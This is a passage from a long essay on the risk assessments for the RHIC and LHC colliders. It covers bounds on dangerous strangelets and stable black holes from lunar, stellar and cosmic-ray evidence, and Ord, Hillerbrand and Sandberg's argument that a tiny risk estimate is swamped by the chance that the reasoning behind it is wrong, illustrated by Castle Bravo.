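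Most of these collisions are less useful than they look. A strangelet made on the Moon would fly on into the soil and would have to survive many further collisions before it stopped. For a strangelet of 20 nucleons with a single negative charge, the reviewers put its chance of survival at

exp[−350 × (γ − 1)]

Here γ is the Lorentz factor, which is 1 for an object at rest and grows without limit as its speed approaches that of light. At a tenth of the speed of light, γ is 1.005 and the strangelet survives about 17% of the time. If a collision leaves the strangelet at rest relative to the midpoint between the two nuclei, it would be almost stationary in the laboratory at RHIC, but on the Moon it would move with a γ of about 100. The exponent would then be close to −35,000, and no strangelet would survive.

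So the bound depends on how the speeds of strangelets are distributed, which nobody can measure for an object that nobody has seen. The reviewers assumed that most strangelets would travel with the fragments of one nucleus or the other, and that a few would therefore be nearly at rest on the Moon. On a cautious version of this assumption, lunar strangelets would survive about a millionth as often as RHIC's. The 10²⁸ collisions then count as 10²², and the bound over ten years is

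2 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10²² = 2 × 10⁻¹¹

The same steps give a bound of 10⁻⁵ for iron at RHIC's energy and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for gold striking iron at the lower energy. For gold striking iron at RHIC's energy, the Moon has provided only about as many useful collisions as RHIC would make in ten years, so its survival gives no bound.

These figures come from the reviewers' 2000 revision. Their 1999 bounds were ten times weaker. In the first version, they allowed for lunar strangelets breaking up in the soil but ignored that the same distribution of speeds would break up most of RHIC's own strangelets too.

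### What the supernova rate rules out

Dar and colleagues wanted a test that would work even if every strangelet appeared at rest between the colliding nuclei. They used collisions in space between two cosmic rays, which occasionally meet almost head-on with almost equal energies, as the beams do in a collider. A strangelet from such a collision would start out slow, and thin interstellar gas would bring it to rest within about 5 million years. It would later fall with that gas into a newly forming star and convert the star into strange matter, releasing about 100 times the energy that an ordinary supernova releases as light and motion.

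The calculation takes p to be the chance that one collision between gold or lead nuclei makes a slow, dangerous strangelet. From the measured flux of cosmic rays, Dar and colleagues found that 10 billion years of collisions would leave about 10⁻⁴¹ × p strangelets in each cubic centimetre of the galaxy. The gas that forms a star like the Sun fills about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres, so the average star would contain 10¹⁶ × p of them. A typical galaxy has about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ stars. Spread over 10 billion years, strangelets would destroy them at a rate of

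2.5 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁶p ÷ 10¹⁰ years = 2.5 × 10¹⁶p stars per year

Astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per thousand years in a galaxy of this kind. Dar and colleagues reasoned that astronomers would have noticed if strangelets had raised that number by half. Limiting supernovae caused by strangelets to fewer than 2.5 per thousand years gives p < 10⁻¹⁹, and multiplying this limit by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions gives an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸.

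They also considered stars that would take thousands or millions of years to turn into strange matter. Such a star would not look like a supernova, but it would shine very brightly, and enough of them would outshine the rest of the galaxy. This usually leads to the same bound. Their most pessimistic assumption, that a star takes 100 times as long to convert as the Earth does, weakens the bound to 2 × 10⁻⁶.

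The RHIC reviewers considered all this too cautious. They argued that iron would make strangelets nearly as well as gold, and that lower energies would make them better than high ones. Both changes add enormously to the number of natural collisions, and in 2000 the reviewers put the resulting bound at about 10⁻²¹. (Their stated factors actually multiply out to something tighter, about 5 × 10⁻²³.)

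The table gives each calculation's upper bound on the chance of a dangerous strangelet in ten years at RHIC. In 1999 Busza and colleagues stated their lunar results as numbers of strangelets, and Kent converted these into probabilities.

| Natural test | Assumption | Busza and colleagues, 1999 | Busza and colleagues, 2000 | Dar and colleagues, 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | Iron is as dangerous as gold, and AGS energy as dangerous as RHIC's | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | |
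| Moon | Iron is as dangerous as gold, but only at RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | |
| Moon | Only gold is dangerous, but AGS energy is enough | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | |
| Moon | Only gold is dangerous, and only at RHIC's energy | No bound | No bound | |
| Stars | Only gold or lead at RHIC's energy; stars explode | | | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Stars | As above, but stars die very slowly | | | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Stars | Iron at AGS energy; stars explode | About 10⁻²² | About 10⁻²¹ | |

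The bounds differ by a factor of 10¹⁶ or more, although both groups used much the same cosmic-ray data. Nearly all of the difference is due to their assumptions about which collisions are dangerous, and those assumptions come from the theory that the natural tests were supposed to back up, so it is hard to say which row gives "the" bound for RHIC.

### How a strangelet could evade both tests

The Moon's survival is little evidence of collider safety if strangelets form only at rest between the colliding nuclei. Theory suggests otherwise, because a strangelet needs many nucleons and most of these fly off with the fragments, but Dar and colleagues took the possibility seriously enough to base their whole calculation on it.

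Their test, which relies on stars collecting strangelets, fails if strangelets decay too soon. A strangelet that lasted longer than a ten-millionth of a second, but far less than the millions of years a star takes to form, would decay harmlessly in space before any star collected it. At RHIC, it would have time to stop in the surrounding material and begin to grow. Busza and colleagues added this point to the revised version of their paper and credited correspondence with Kent and with Walter Wagner, a critic of the machine. Decay does not weaken the lunar test, because a strangelet that came to rest in lunar soil would also have time to react before it decayed.

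Both tests could therefore miss a dangerous strangelet only if collisions made it exclusively at rest and its lifetime fell in the right range. The reviewers called the required distribution of speeds "bizarre" and the required lifetime "highly contrived", and both descriptions seem fair. But they conceded that there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the risk. That left the theoretical argument that the four conditions would not all hold.

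Dar and colleagues mention one more loophole in the argument, mostly to show how far-fetched such hypotheses become. Strange matter might be stable only in lumps smaller than the Earth, in which case every star could contain a harmless Earth-sized core of it and astronomers might never know. They estimated that this would require the theory's constants to have the right values to about one part in 10⁴⁹.

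### Strangelets at the LHC

The LHC also collides lead nuclei, for which the stellar test gives a much weaker bound. Cosmic rays become rarer as their energy rises, and Dar and colleagues calculated that moving from RHIC's energy to the LHC's would reduce the safety margin by a factor of about 53,000. That would weaken their main bound to about 1 in 1,000, assuming the same number of collisions. They thought the actual danger was far lower, but they advised either improving the stellar limits or relying more on the physics of the collisions themselves.

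CERN's LHC Safety Study Group took the second course in its 2003 report, written by Jean-Paul Blaizot and five colleagues. The group compared three ways a collision might make a strangelet. Strangelets might emerge from the hot debris in proportions set by its temperature, as other particles do. Particles already flying apart might stick together to form one. Or the debris might shed strange antiquarks as it cooled, becoming steadily richer in strange quarks, a process called distillation. The group concluded that there was no basis for any conceivable threat.

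By 2008 RHIC had produced enough data to check these mechanisms. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) reported in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that the proportions of different particles matched those expected from a simple source at about 1.6 trillion degrees. Even the omega baryon, a rare particle made of three strange quarks, fitted the pattern. A strangelet would break up at some tens of billions of degrees, so they compared the chance of making one to that of producing an ice cube in a furnace. They also found no sign of distillation, which would need a long-lived source containing many nucleons, whereas the real source fell apart within 10⁻²³ seconds.

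The LHC's debris would be at least as hot as RHIC's and would contain fewer nucleons in a given volume. If this reasoning is right, each new machine is less likely to make a strangelet than the one before it, and the harmless record of older accelerators is evidence that newer ones are safe.

RHIC had also collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in mass, and these collisions behaved like those of gold. The speeds of all the particles RHIC produced were spread at least as widely as its reviewers had assumed for strangelets. Both results support the lunar test but do not quite prove it, since known particles may be a poor guide to an unknown one. Still, a strangelet that appeared only at rest would have to behave unlike everything else produced in the same collision. This evidence does not give a probability. Ellis and colleagues conclude that strangelets are less likely at the LHC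 than at RHIC, without saying how likely they are at either.

### Why black holes seemed impossible at RHIC

Any mass becomes a black hole if it is squeezed within a radius of 2GM/c². The RHIC reviewers divided this radius by the size of the region in which a collision concentrates its energy, so a ratio of 1 would mean a black hole. They deliberately overestimated the ratio by assuming 10,000 GeV of energy in a region 10⁻¹⁵ centimetres across, and reported a result of 10⁻²². They called this "outlandishly small" and saw no point in refining the estimate.

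It does not follow from their own inputs. An energy of 10,000 GeV corresponds to a mass of about 1.8 × 10⁻²⁰ grams, which would become a black hole at a radius of about 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ centimetres:

2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ ÷ 10⁻¹⁵ = 2.6 × 10⁻³³

The published figure is too large by a factor of about 10¹¹. This error is on the cautious side, so correcting it strengthens the conclusion. An equally large error in the other direction would have mattered more, but gravity would still have been far too weak.

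### How extra dimensions reopened the question

The estimate for RHIC assumes that gravity obeys its familiar law down to the smallest distances. In the late 1990s theorists began to explore the possibility that it does not. If space has extra dimensions, curled up or warped so that we do not notice them, gravity could spread into them. It would then look weak at ordinary distances but strengthen much faster than usual as two objects came very close together.

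Physicists usually put the Planck scale, the energy at which gravity becomes strong, at about 10¹⁶ TeV, far beyond the reach of any collider. In some newer theories it could be as low as 1 TeV, in which case the LHC might make black holes. *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (Plaga, 2008) cites a predicted rate as high as one per second.

Almost everyone expected these holes to vanish. Stephen Hawking had shown in the 1970s that black holes should radiate energy and shrink, and *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) put the natural lifetime of such small ones at around 10⁻²⁷ seconds. No experiment has detected this radiation. Giddings and Mangano acknowledge that Hawking's original derivation relied on assumptions that are apparently wrong, but later derivations reach the same result without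 them.

Another, simpler argument is that in quantum mechanics, a heavy object decays unless some conserved quantity prevents it. A black hole made from two quarks has only the conserved quantities the quarks had, so nothing stops it from turning back into ordinary particles. Giddings and Mangano found this argument convincing, but for their analysis they assumed it was wrong and asked what a stable black hole would do.

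### Why a neutral black hole could pass through the Earth

Ellis and colleagues began with a count. Cosmic rays with enough energy to match the LHC strike each square centimetre of the Earth about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ times a second. The Earth has a surface of 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres and is 4.5 billion years old, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds:

5 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 5 × 10¹⁸ × 1.4 × 10¹⁷ = 3.5 × 10²²

"Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions" estimates that each of the LHC's two main detectors would record about 10¹⁷ proton collisions over its lifetime. Cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth and, by the paper's estimate, 10³¹ across the visible universe.

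These numbers are weaker evidence of safety than they seem if the black holes are stable. A cosmic ray needs an energy of about 10⁸ GeV to make a hole of 14 TeV, and the hole keeps nearly all of the cosmic ray's momentum, so it moves at almost the speed of light, with a Lorentz factor of about 7,000. The two LHC beams have opposite momentum, so a few of the holes they make might move at less than 11 kilometres per second, slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them. Giddings and Mangano expected most LHC holes to be too fast for this, but assumed that some would stay.

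If the fast holes carry electric charge, the Earth's survival is still evidence of safety, because charged holes slow down as they interact with the electrons and nuclei they pass. Giddings and Mangano calculated that the Earth would stop charged holes of up to about 7 TeV, and that the Sun would stop ones far heavier than the LHC could make. The same reasoning covers magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles that could destroy protons in some theories, because matter slows them about 100 times more strongly.

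A neutral black hole would interact with matter only through gravity, and it would be so small that it might hit only one particle while passing through the Earth and out into space. The Sun would not stop it either. Such holes could have passed through the Earth for billions of years without leaving a trace, and the first one to stay would be one made at low speed in a collider.

This requires holes to lose their charge but not evaporate, which is an odd combination. Most holes would start out charged, because the quarks that make them are charged. They would lose that charge through the creation of pairs of particles in a strong electric field, a process that rests on much the same quantum principles as Hawking's radiation. Those principles would therefore have to hold in one case and fail in the other. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which this happens, but they could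 not strictly exclude one, so they looked for objects denser than the Sun.

### How white dwarfs and neutron stars close the gap

A white dwarf is the burnt-out core of a star, with roughly the mass of the Sun in a ball the size of the Earth. A neutron star is even denser. In matter this dense, even an electrically neutral black hole would hit enough particles to slow down and stop, and it would then start to consume the star. Astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old, so if cosmic rays make such black holes, the holes must grow too slowly to be dangerous.

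The growth rate depends on how far the extra dimensions extend. A newly made hole would be about 10⁻¹⁹ metres across, and at first it would have to pull nuclei away from the electrical forces that bind them to their neighbours. Its reach would grow quickly for as long as the stronger, higher-dimensional gravity applied. Beyond a certain distance, the crossover radius, gravity returns to its ordinary weak form and the growth slows down. Giddings and Mangano divided the possibilities at this radius:

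- If it is below about 20 nanometres, a hole inside the Earth would not grow significantly before the solar system reached the end of its natural life.
- If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

The two ranges overlap, so at every crossover radius, a black hole that could threaten the Earth would also destroy the stars. The calculation used the fastest plausible growth for the Earth and the slowest for the stars, which makes the overlap more convincing than if both figures were best guesses.

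The argument from stars also depended on several other calculations. Strong magnetic fields deflect cosmic rays or drain their energy before they reach a star's surface, so the argument relies on white dwarfs with weak fields. Neutron stars usually have very strong fields, so for them Giddings and Mangano considered cosmic rays that strike a companion star and produce a black hole, which then flies into the neutron star. They also assumed that the most energetic cosmic rays were heavy nuclei, which share their energy among many nucleons and so would make fewer black holes than single protons.

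Ellis and colleagues adopted these results in the 2008 safety report. Michelangelo Mangano was an author of both papers, so on this point the report is better seen as a summary of his calculation than as a second check.

### Plaga's objection and the reply

Rainer Plaga's objection appeared in August 2008, a month before the LHC first circulated beams. Giddings and Mangano had considered black holes that evaporate at once and those that never radiate. Plaga proposed an intermediate case based on Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms's 2002 model, in which small black holes radiate very weakly at first and more strongly as they gain mass.

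In his example, a hole caught in the Earth grows to about one kilogram within a few thousandths of a second. By then its radiation pushes back the infalling matter strongly enough to stop its growth. It keeps radiating at about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, equal to a 12-megaton bomb every second and 1,300 times the heat that flows out of the Earth's interior. On the surface this would destroy the laboratory and its surroundings, and deep underground it would eventually overheat the whole planet.

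Such a hole would add less than a millionth of the Sun's brightness to a white dwarf, too little for astronomers to notice, and would take far longer than the star's present age to consume it. If Plaga was right, the survival of white dwarfs was no evidence that the Earth was safe, because such a hole could ruin the Earth without noticeably changing a white dwarf.

Giddings and Mangano replied the same month, in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008), that the scenario was inconsistent. Plaga gives the hole a radius of 10⁻⁷ metres when calculating how fast it swallows matter, but he calculates its radiation by scaling down from a 190,000-kilogram hole that obeys the ordinary law of gravity, which would have a radius of only about 3 × 10⁻²² metres. Smaller black holes are hotter and so radiate more strongly. By Hawking's formula, a hole with a radius of 10⁻⁷ metres emits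 about a ten-millionth of a watt, and Plaga's figure is more than 10²³ times as large.

Without the intense radiation, nothing would hold back the infalling matter, so the hole would behave like the ones that Giddings and Mangano had already studied and would destroy white dwarfs as well as planets. In 2009, Casadio and Harms, whose model Plaga had borrowed, calculated the growth with Sergio Fabi and also argued against a catastrophe. Plaga replied to both criticisms in a revised version of his paper and kept his conclusion. He correctly maintained that nobody knows the shape of a black hole about as large as the extra dimension, but his scenario requires the hole to be large when it absorbs matter and tiny when it radiates.

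Plaga's second argument, as Johnson points out, does not depend on the alternative model. Giddings and Mangano had assumed that every black hole has at least three times the Planck mass, because their equations are unreliable below that. Plaga accepted this as a sensible limit for ordinary research, but objected that being unable to predict how lighter holes behave does not show that a collider cannot make them. Such holes might interact so weakly that they would pass through a white dwarf too.

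This objection is harder to dismiss. It doesn't affect the main reason for expecting safety, which is that these holes should decay at once, but it does show a gap in the stellar argument, which was meant to hold even if they didn't. The gap may have widened since. If the Planck scale is above about 5 TeV, three times that scale exceeds the LHC's energy, and Giddings and Mangano's equations would be unreliable for any hole the collider could make.

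### What the colliders have shown since

Searches at the LHC have found no black holes. A black hole that evaporated would produce a spray of many energetic particles. In 2018 the CMS collaboration, which runs one of the two main detectors, reported no excess of such events. In the models they tested, this ruled out black holes with minimum masses of up to about 10 TeV. A black hole that did not evaporate would carry off energy that the detectors would register as missing, but searches for missing energy have found no sign of extra dimensions either. The theories that made LHC black holes seem possible have lost much of their appeal as a result, though the experiments cannot exclude extra dimensions that appear only at higher energies.

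Ellis and colleagues had said that the first thousand or so lead collisions would test their strangelet argument. Results from ALICE, the detector built for those collisions, agreed with it. The particles again emerged in the proportions expected from a very hot source, at a temperature close to RHIC's, and there was almost no surplus of matter over antimatter from which a strangelet could form.

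RHIC's reviewers based their bounds on ten years of operation and 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions, but the collider ran for 25 years and made more than 3 × 10¹⁴ collisions of all kinds. The two totals are not directly comparable, because many of the actual collisions were between protons, which could hardly make a strangelet. But every bound in the table rises in proportion to the number of heavy-ion collisions, so a bound calculated for ten years at the design rate does not cover a longer run at a higher rate.

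The same scaling applies to the High-Luminosity LHC, whose energy will be close to the original design. Even if the upgrade produced ten times as many collisions in total, cosmic rays would still have produced the equivalent of about 10,000 such programmes on Earth. The arguments about dense stars concern whether a black hole would be dangerous at all, so more collisions do not affect them. Brookhaven's Electron-Ion Collider will have less energy per collision than RHIC and raises no new question of this kind.

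A larger collider would need new calculations. CERN is studying a successor to the LHC that could collide protons at close to 100 TeV. A cosmic ray would need about 50 times as much energy to match those collisions as it needs to match the LHC's. Such cosmic rays exist, but they are far rarer, and Giddings and Mangano calculated their stellar limits only for black holes of up to 14 TeV.

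## What a tiny probability means when the argument itself may be wrong

Physicists have never published a probability for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. But *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the analysis of white dwarfs and neutron stars, put it below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. That is far smaller than the chance that a careful physicist has made a mistake in a long calculation, so the figure describes the risk only if the reasoning behind it is right.

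Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this point into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A safety report can only give P(X|A), the probability of X if A is true. The probability that people actually care about is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(not A) is the probability that the argument rests on a wrong theory, model or calculation. P(X|not A) is the probability of catastrophe if it does. Safety reports leave out the product of these two probabilities.

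Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. Then

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The reader's estimate of the risk should be about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the error term. The estimate would still be about one in a million if the report had put the risk at 10⁻⁴⁰ or called disaster impossible. Both of the reader's inputs are invented for illustration, but the error term is much larger than the report's figure for any inputs whose product is well above 10⁻⁹.

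If the argument behind a one-in-a-billion estimate is flawed, correcting it can lower the probability by at most one in a billion but could raise it by far more. Ord and colleagues accept that, for ordinary risks, a flawed argument could just as easily have overstated the danger. They also apply the formula to their own method. If there is a 90% chance that the method is wrong and the report's figure of 10⁻⁹ should stand, and a 10% chance that the method's figure of 10⁻⁶ is right, the weighted average is still about 10⁻⁷.

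### How often scientific work is wrong

Retractions give a rough minimum for the chance that a published argument is wrong. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a large biomedical database. A statistical model cited by Ord and colleagues suggests that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In another sample, honest mistakes, not misconduct, caused most retractions.

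Other evidence concerns arithmetic. Hospital staff give the wrong dose roughly 1 to 2% of the time, although they know that lives depend on it. Ord and colleagues assume that risk analysts do better, and suggest a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake in each simple calculation. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors.

These rates are a poor guide to particle physics, and most of the errors in the two journals were slips in rounding or copying, which rarely overturn a conclusion. But a long argument has more steps where a serious error could occur. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in Dar, De Rújula and Heinz's calculation of the strangelet risk from the supernova rate. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious error, the chance of one somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3%. The risk from such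 an error would stay below the calculation's own bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ only if the chance of disaster given an error were below about 7 in a million.

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three levels:

- **Theory.** The general laws may not hold in the case at hand. In the 19th century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. He left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had discovered.
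- **Model.** The laws may be right while the description of the particular system leaves something out. Someone predicting an asteroid's path has to decide which other planets to include.
- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

The chance that an argument is sound is the chance that the theory is adequate, times the chance that the model is adequate given the theory, times the chance that the calculation is correct. Analysts usually vary the numbers they put into a model, but this tests only part of the model's adequacy, since a better estimate of an asteroid's speed doesn't help if the model leaves out Jupiter's gravity.

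### Castle Bravo

The standard example of a model failure is Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States exploded at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Its fuel contained two kinds of lithium. The designers expected the heavier kind, lithium-7, to do almost nothing. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference site on weapons history, fast neutrons from the fusion reactions instead split it into helium and tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses very readily. The explosion was equivalent to about 15 megatons of TNT. (Ord and colleagues wrongly call this reaction a "decay" and credit it with most of the energy. About 10 of the 15 megatons came from fission in the bomb's uranium casing, although the extra fusion helped to drive it.)

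Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives Castle Bravo's predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons. The Nuclear Weapon Archive gives 6, with a range of 4 to 8, and the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) also gives 6. The actual yield was two and a half times the usual prediction of 6 megatons, and a little over twice the 7-megaton figure. Exactly how the designers miscalculated was still classified in 2014, so the public explanation may be incomplete.

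Wrong yield predictions were common in Bravo's test series. The designers had stated a yield range for each of five devices, and four of the five yields fell outside their ranges.

| Test | Predicted yield and range before the series, megatons | Actual yield, megatons |
|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 6 (4 to 8) | 15 |
| Romeo | 4 (1.5 to 7) | 11 |
| Union | 3 to 4 (1 to 6) | 6.9 |
| Koon | 1 (0.33 to 2.5) | 0.11 |
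| Nectar | 1.8 (1 to 2.5) | 1.69 |

The errors had more than one cause. Koon fizzled, reportedly because neutrons from its first stage heated the second too early. These were new designs, so the table is better evidence about first attempts than about weapons physics in general, but Trinity was also a first attempt.

Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*, cite a message of 18 February 1954 in which the designers gave an upper limit of about 15 megatons, "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". This contradicts popular accounts, which usually say that the 15-megaton yield took everyone by surprise. William Ogle, who led the scientific group at the test, had been even more cautious in December 1953, when he told planners to position aircraft as though the yield might exceed 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet worked for Los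 Alamos and a defence agency, so they had some reason to defend the test's organisers, but the message predates the explosion.

So the best estimate of the yield was wrong, but the safety limit held. Fallout still overexposed about 665 islanders to radiation, because the forecasters had made too little allowance for debris from the top of the mushroom cloud, in the stratosphere. Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that the islands would have been contaminated even at the predicted yield. The generous safety margin on yield did not protect the islanders from the mistake about fallout.

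For atmospheric ignition, Bravo is a warning about omitted processes more than about safety margins. An error by a factor of two and a half is trivial next to the hundred-million-fold energy shortfall that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated. The closer parallel is their unspecified "less simple mode of burning", which would have been a process missing from the model.

### The black holes that colliders could not make

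In 1999 black holes looked like the easiest collider fear to dismiss. Johnson recounts that Frank Wilczek, one of RHIC's reviewers, called black hole production there not credible. Dar and colleagues thought strangelets were the hard case. In their view, black holes and vacuum decay involved relatively simple theory and allowed "correspondingly uncontroversial" conclusions.

By 2001, the physicists Savas Dimopoulos and Greg Landsberg were proposing to test Hawking's theory of black hole radiation using black holes made at the LHC, assuming that space has extra dimensions. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, notes that advances in string theory had undermined Wilczek's argument that accelerators could not make black holes.

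This was a failure of theory, because the reviewers had applied the ordinary law of gravity at distances far smaller than any at which experimenters had tested it. Their enormous numerical margin was no protection, since every part of it came from the same law. The reviewers' confidence was also a poor guide, because the part of the safety argument that seemed simplest was the first to fail.

The reversal mattered less for RHIC than for the LHC. Two colliding nucleons at RHIC had a combined energy of about 0.2 TeV, below even the 1 TeV at which gravity might become strong in the new theories. The LHC has found no black holes, so the old conclusion may still be true of both machines. P(X|not A) is so hard to estimate partly because a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

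### Why a planet's survival is weak evidence

The collider reviews relied heavily on the absence of past disasters. If natural collisions eventually destroyed all but one of 1,000 planets, the inhabitants of that one would look back on a perfect safety record, just as the inhabitants of all 1,000 would if the collisions were harmless. Survivors therefore can't use the record to tell which case they are in.

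This is called an observer selection effect, and Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) applied it to the colliders in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*. The Earth's survival does not rule out that vacuum decay sterilises a typical region of space every 10,000 years, because ours might have been extraordinarily lucky. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) applies the same reasoning to the Earth's record of past natural catastrophes, which observers can only read on a planet where intelligent life survived them.

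One way around this problem is to look at objects whose destruction would have left us alive. If Mars had collapsed into a black hole or a ball of strange matter, its gravity would still disturb the orbits of the other planets, and astronomers would have noticed that no planet was visible there. Many stars have survived for more than 10 billion years. The supernova rate and the white dwarfs used in the collider reviews are good evidence for the same reason. The Moon is weaker evidence, because whatever destroyed it might have destroyed the Earth as well.

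None of this works for vacuum decay. The bubble travels at the speed of light, so nobody could see it destroy something else before it arrived. Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age instead. If decay strikes a region of space once in every τ years on average, the chance that a region lasts for a time t is

e^(−t/τ)

With a small τ, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early, because few regions would last long enough to produce late ones. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Using an estimate of when habitable planets formed, Tegmark and Bostrom found with 95% confidence that τ is more than 2.5 billion years, and with 99.9% confidence that it is more than 1.1 billion. That limits natural catastrophes of this kind to about one in a billion years. They took from the RHIC review that nature triggers such events at least 1,000 times as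 often as a collider would, which gives

10⁻⁹ ÷ 10³ = 10⁻¹² per year

for the risk from accelerators.

In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent found two faults. One concerns dangers such as strangelets and asteroids, which can only destroy a planet that already exists. A planet that formed late has the same chance of surviving these dangers for its first few billion years as one that formed early, so its formation date is no evidence of how great the danger is. In their revised version, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and use the Earth's formation date only for vacuum decay. The reasoning holds for vacuum decay because the Earth could never have formed in a region that had already decayed.

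Kent also objected to the factor of 1,000. He wrote that, on sufficiently conservative assumptions, the RHIC review supports a factor of only 10, which would weaken the bound to 10⁻¹⁰ a year. The revision does not address this objection. The objection hardly matters for vacuum decay, where natural collisions outnumber RHIC's by more than 10²⁵ even if only gold nuclei count, but it makes 10⁻¹² doubtful as a bound on everything a collider might do.

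Ord and colleagues use the episode as evidence for their thesis. RHIC had run for five years before anyone described this gap in its safety argument in print, and the first attempt to fix the gap also contained an error.

### How much independent arguments help

The chance of error shrinks if several different arguments reach the same conclusion. Two arguments that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong have a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of both being wrong, if their errors are unrelated.

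Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano's work on black holes for making three successive arguments, based on evaporation, electric charge and the survival of dense stars. The first two are linked, which would normally be a weakness but helps here, because black holes that cannot evaporate probably cannot lose their charge either, and the survival of ordinary stars then counts as evidence of safety. But the same two physicists worked out all three arguments, so something they both overlooked could affect every one.

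The lunar and stellar tests for strangelets are only partly independent. They fail under different conditions, but both draw on similar cosmic-ray data and similar judgements about which collisions count.

By 1946 there were two fairly independent arguments that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, the Los Alamos calculation and Bethe's comparison with stars. A wrong cross section for nitrogen would weaken the first but barely affect the second. It's much less clear that the project had both arguments in July 1945, when it tested the bomb. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculation, and having a "red team" argue for danger while a "blue team" tries to assess it neutrally. Because of secrecy, no outsider could do either for Trinity.

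### What follows if the argument is wrong

A flaw in a safety argument does not make the disaster likely. If an engineer finds a mistake in the calculations for a bridge, the bridge will usually stand anyway.

This reply works best for the bomb, because we can change the doubtful inputs and see whether the conclusion changes. Doubling the assumed rate of nitrogen fusion would push the lowest safety factor below 1, but the Trinity bomb would still have been far too small to start a self-sustaining reaction. Most of the errors we can identify would not change the conclusion, but we cannot test for errors that nobody has thought of.

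It works less well for the colliders. Ord and colleagues supposed, for illustration, that society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance that the safety argument was wrong and disaster followed would have to stay below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only 1 in 10,000 arguments of this quality were seriously wrong, the chance of disaster when the argument was wrong would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument.

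They were probably too pessimistic here. When the 1999 argument about black holes failed, other reasons for thinking a disaster unlikely remained. Black holes would still have had to form, fail to decay, lose their charge, stay inside the Earth and grow quickly, even though the same process had not destroyed the stars. A probability well below 0.15% seems reasonable for all of these conditions holding together. But the physics behind each condition could also be wrong, and none of them comes close to justifying 10⁻⁴⁰.

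### Whether physical law can exclude a disaster

Some physicists object to assigning probabilities to certain events because they consider those events impossible. Busza and colleagues wrote in 1999 that the disaster scenarios at RHIC were "firmly excluded by compelling arguments based on well-established physical laws". Ellis and colleagues, writing about the LHC, said that all known theoretical frameworks exclude stable, neutral black holes.

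In the formula, this sets P(X|A) to zero but leaves the error term unchanged. The physicists make a better point when they say that the chance of the argument being wrong can itself be tiny if a law has survived enough tests, which is why perpetual motion needs no risk assessment. Dar and colleagues also object, fairly, that someone can always invent a special hypothesis to defeat any argument. Taken far enough, such doubts would rule out dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects dropping a pencil to the end of the world, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to be fatal and the two possibilities cancel out. Physicists have, however, described mechanisms by which a collider might cause a catastrophe.

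Appealing to physical laws is a strong argument against ignition by the bomb, because the case relied mainly on well-tested electrical forces. But Bravo's designers also knew the relevant laws and still left out a reaction. Known laws could therefore make ignition very implausible without guaranteeing that the model was complete.

The weak point in a collider safety argument depends on the scenario. The laws governing strangelets are well established, but nobody can solve the equations. The law of gravity that ruled out black holes was well established only at much larger distances. Physicists build colliders to reach conditions in which they have not yet tested their theories, so those theories alone cannot show that a collider is safe. Cosmic rays are useful evidence because they have already produced some of those conditions, whichever theory is right. Dar and colleagues concluded that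 RHIC was safe "beyond reasonable doubt", which claims less than "firmly excluded" and is easier to defend.

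## What probability of global catastrophe was treated as acceptable

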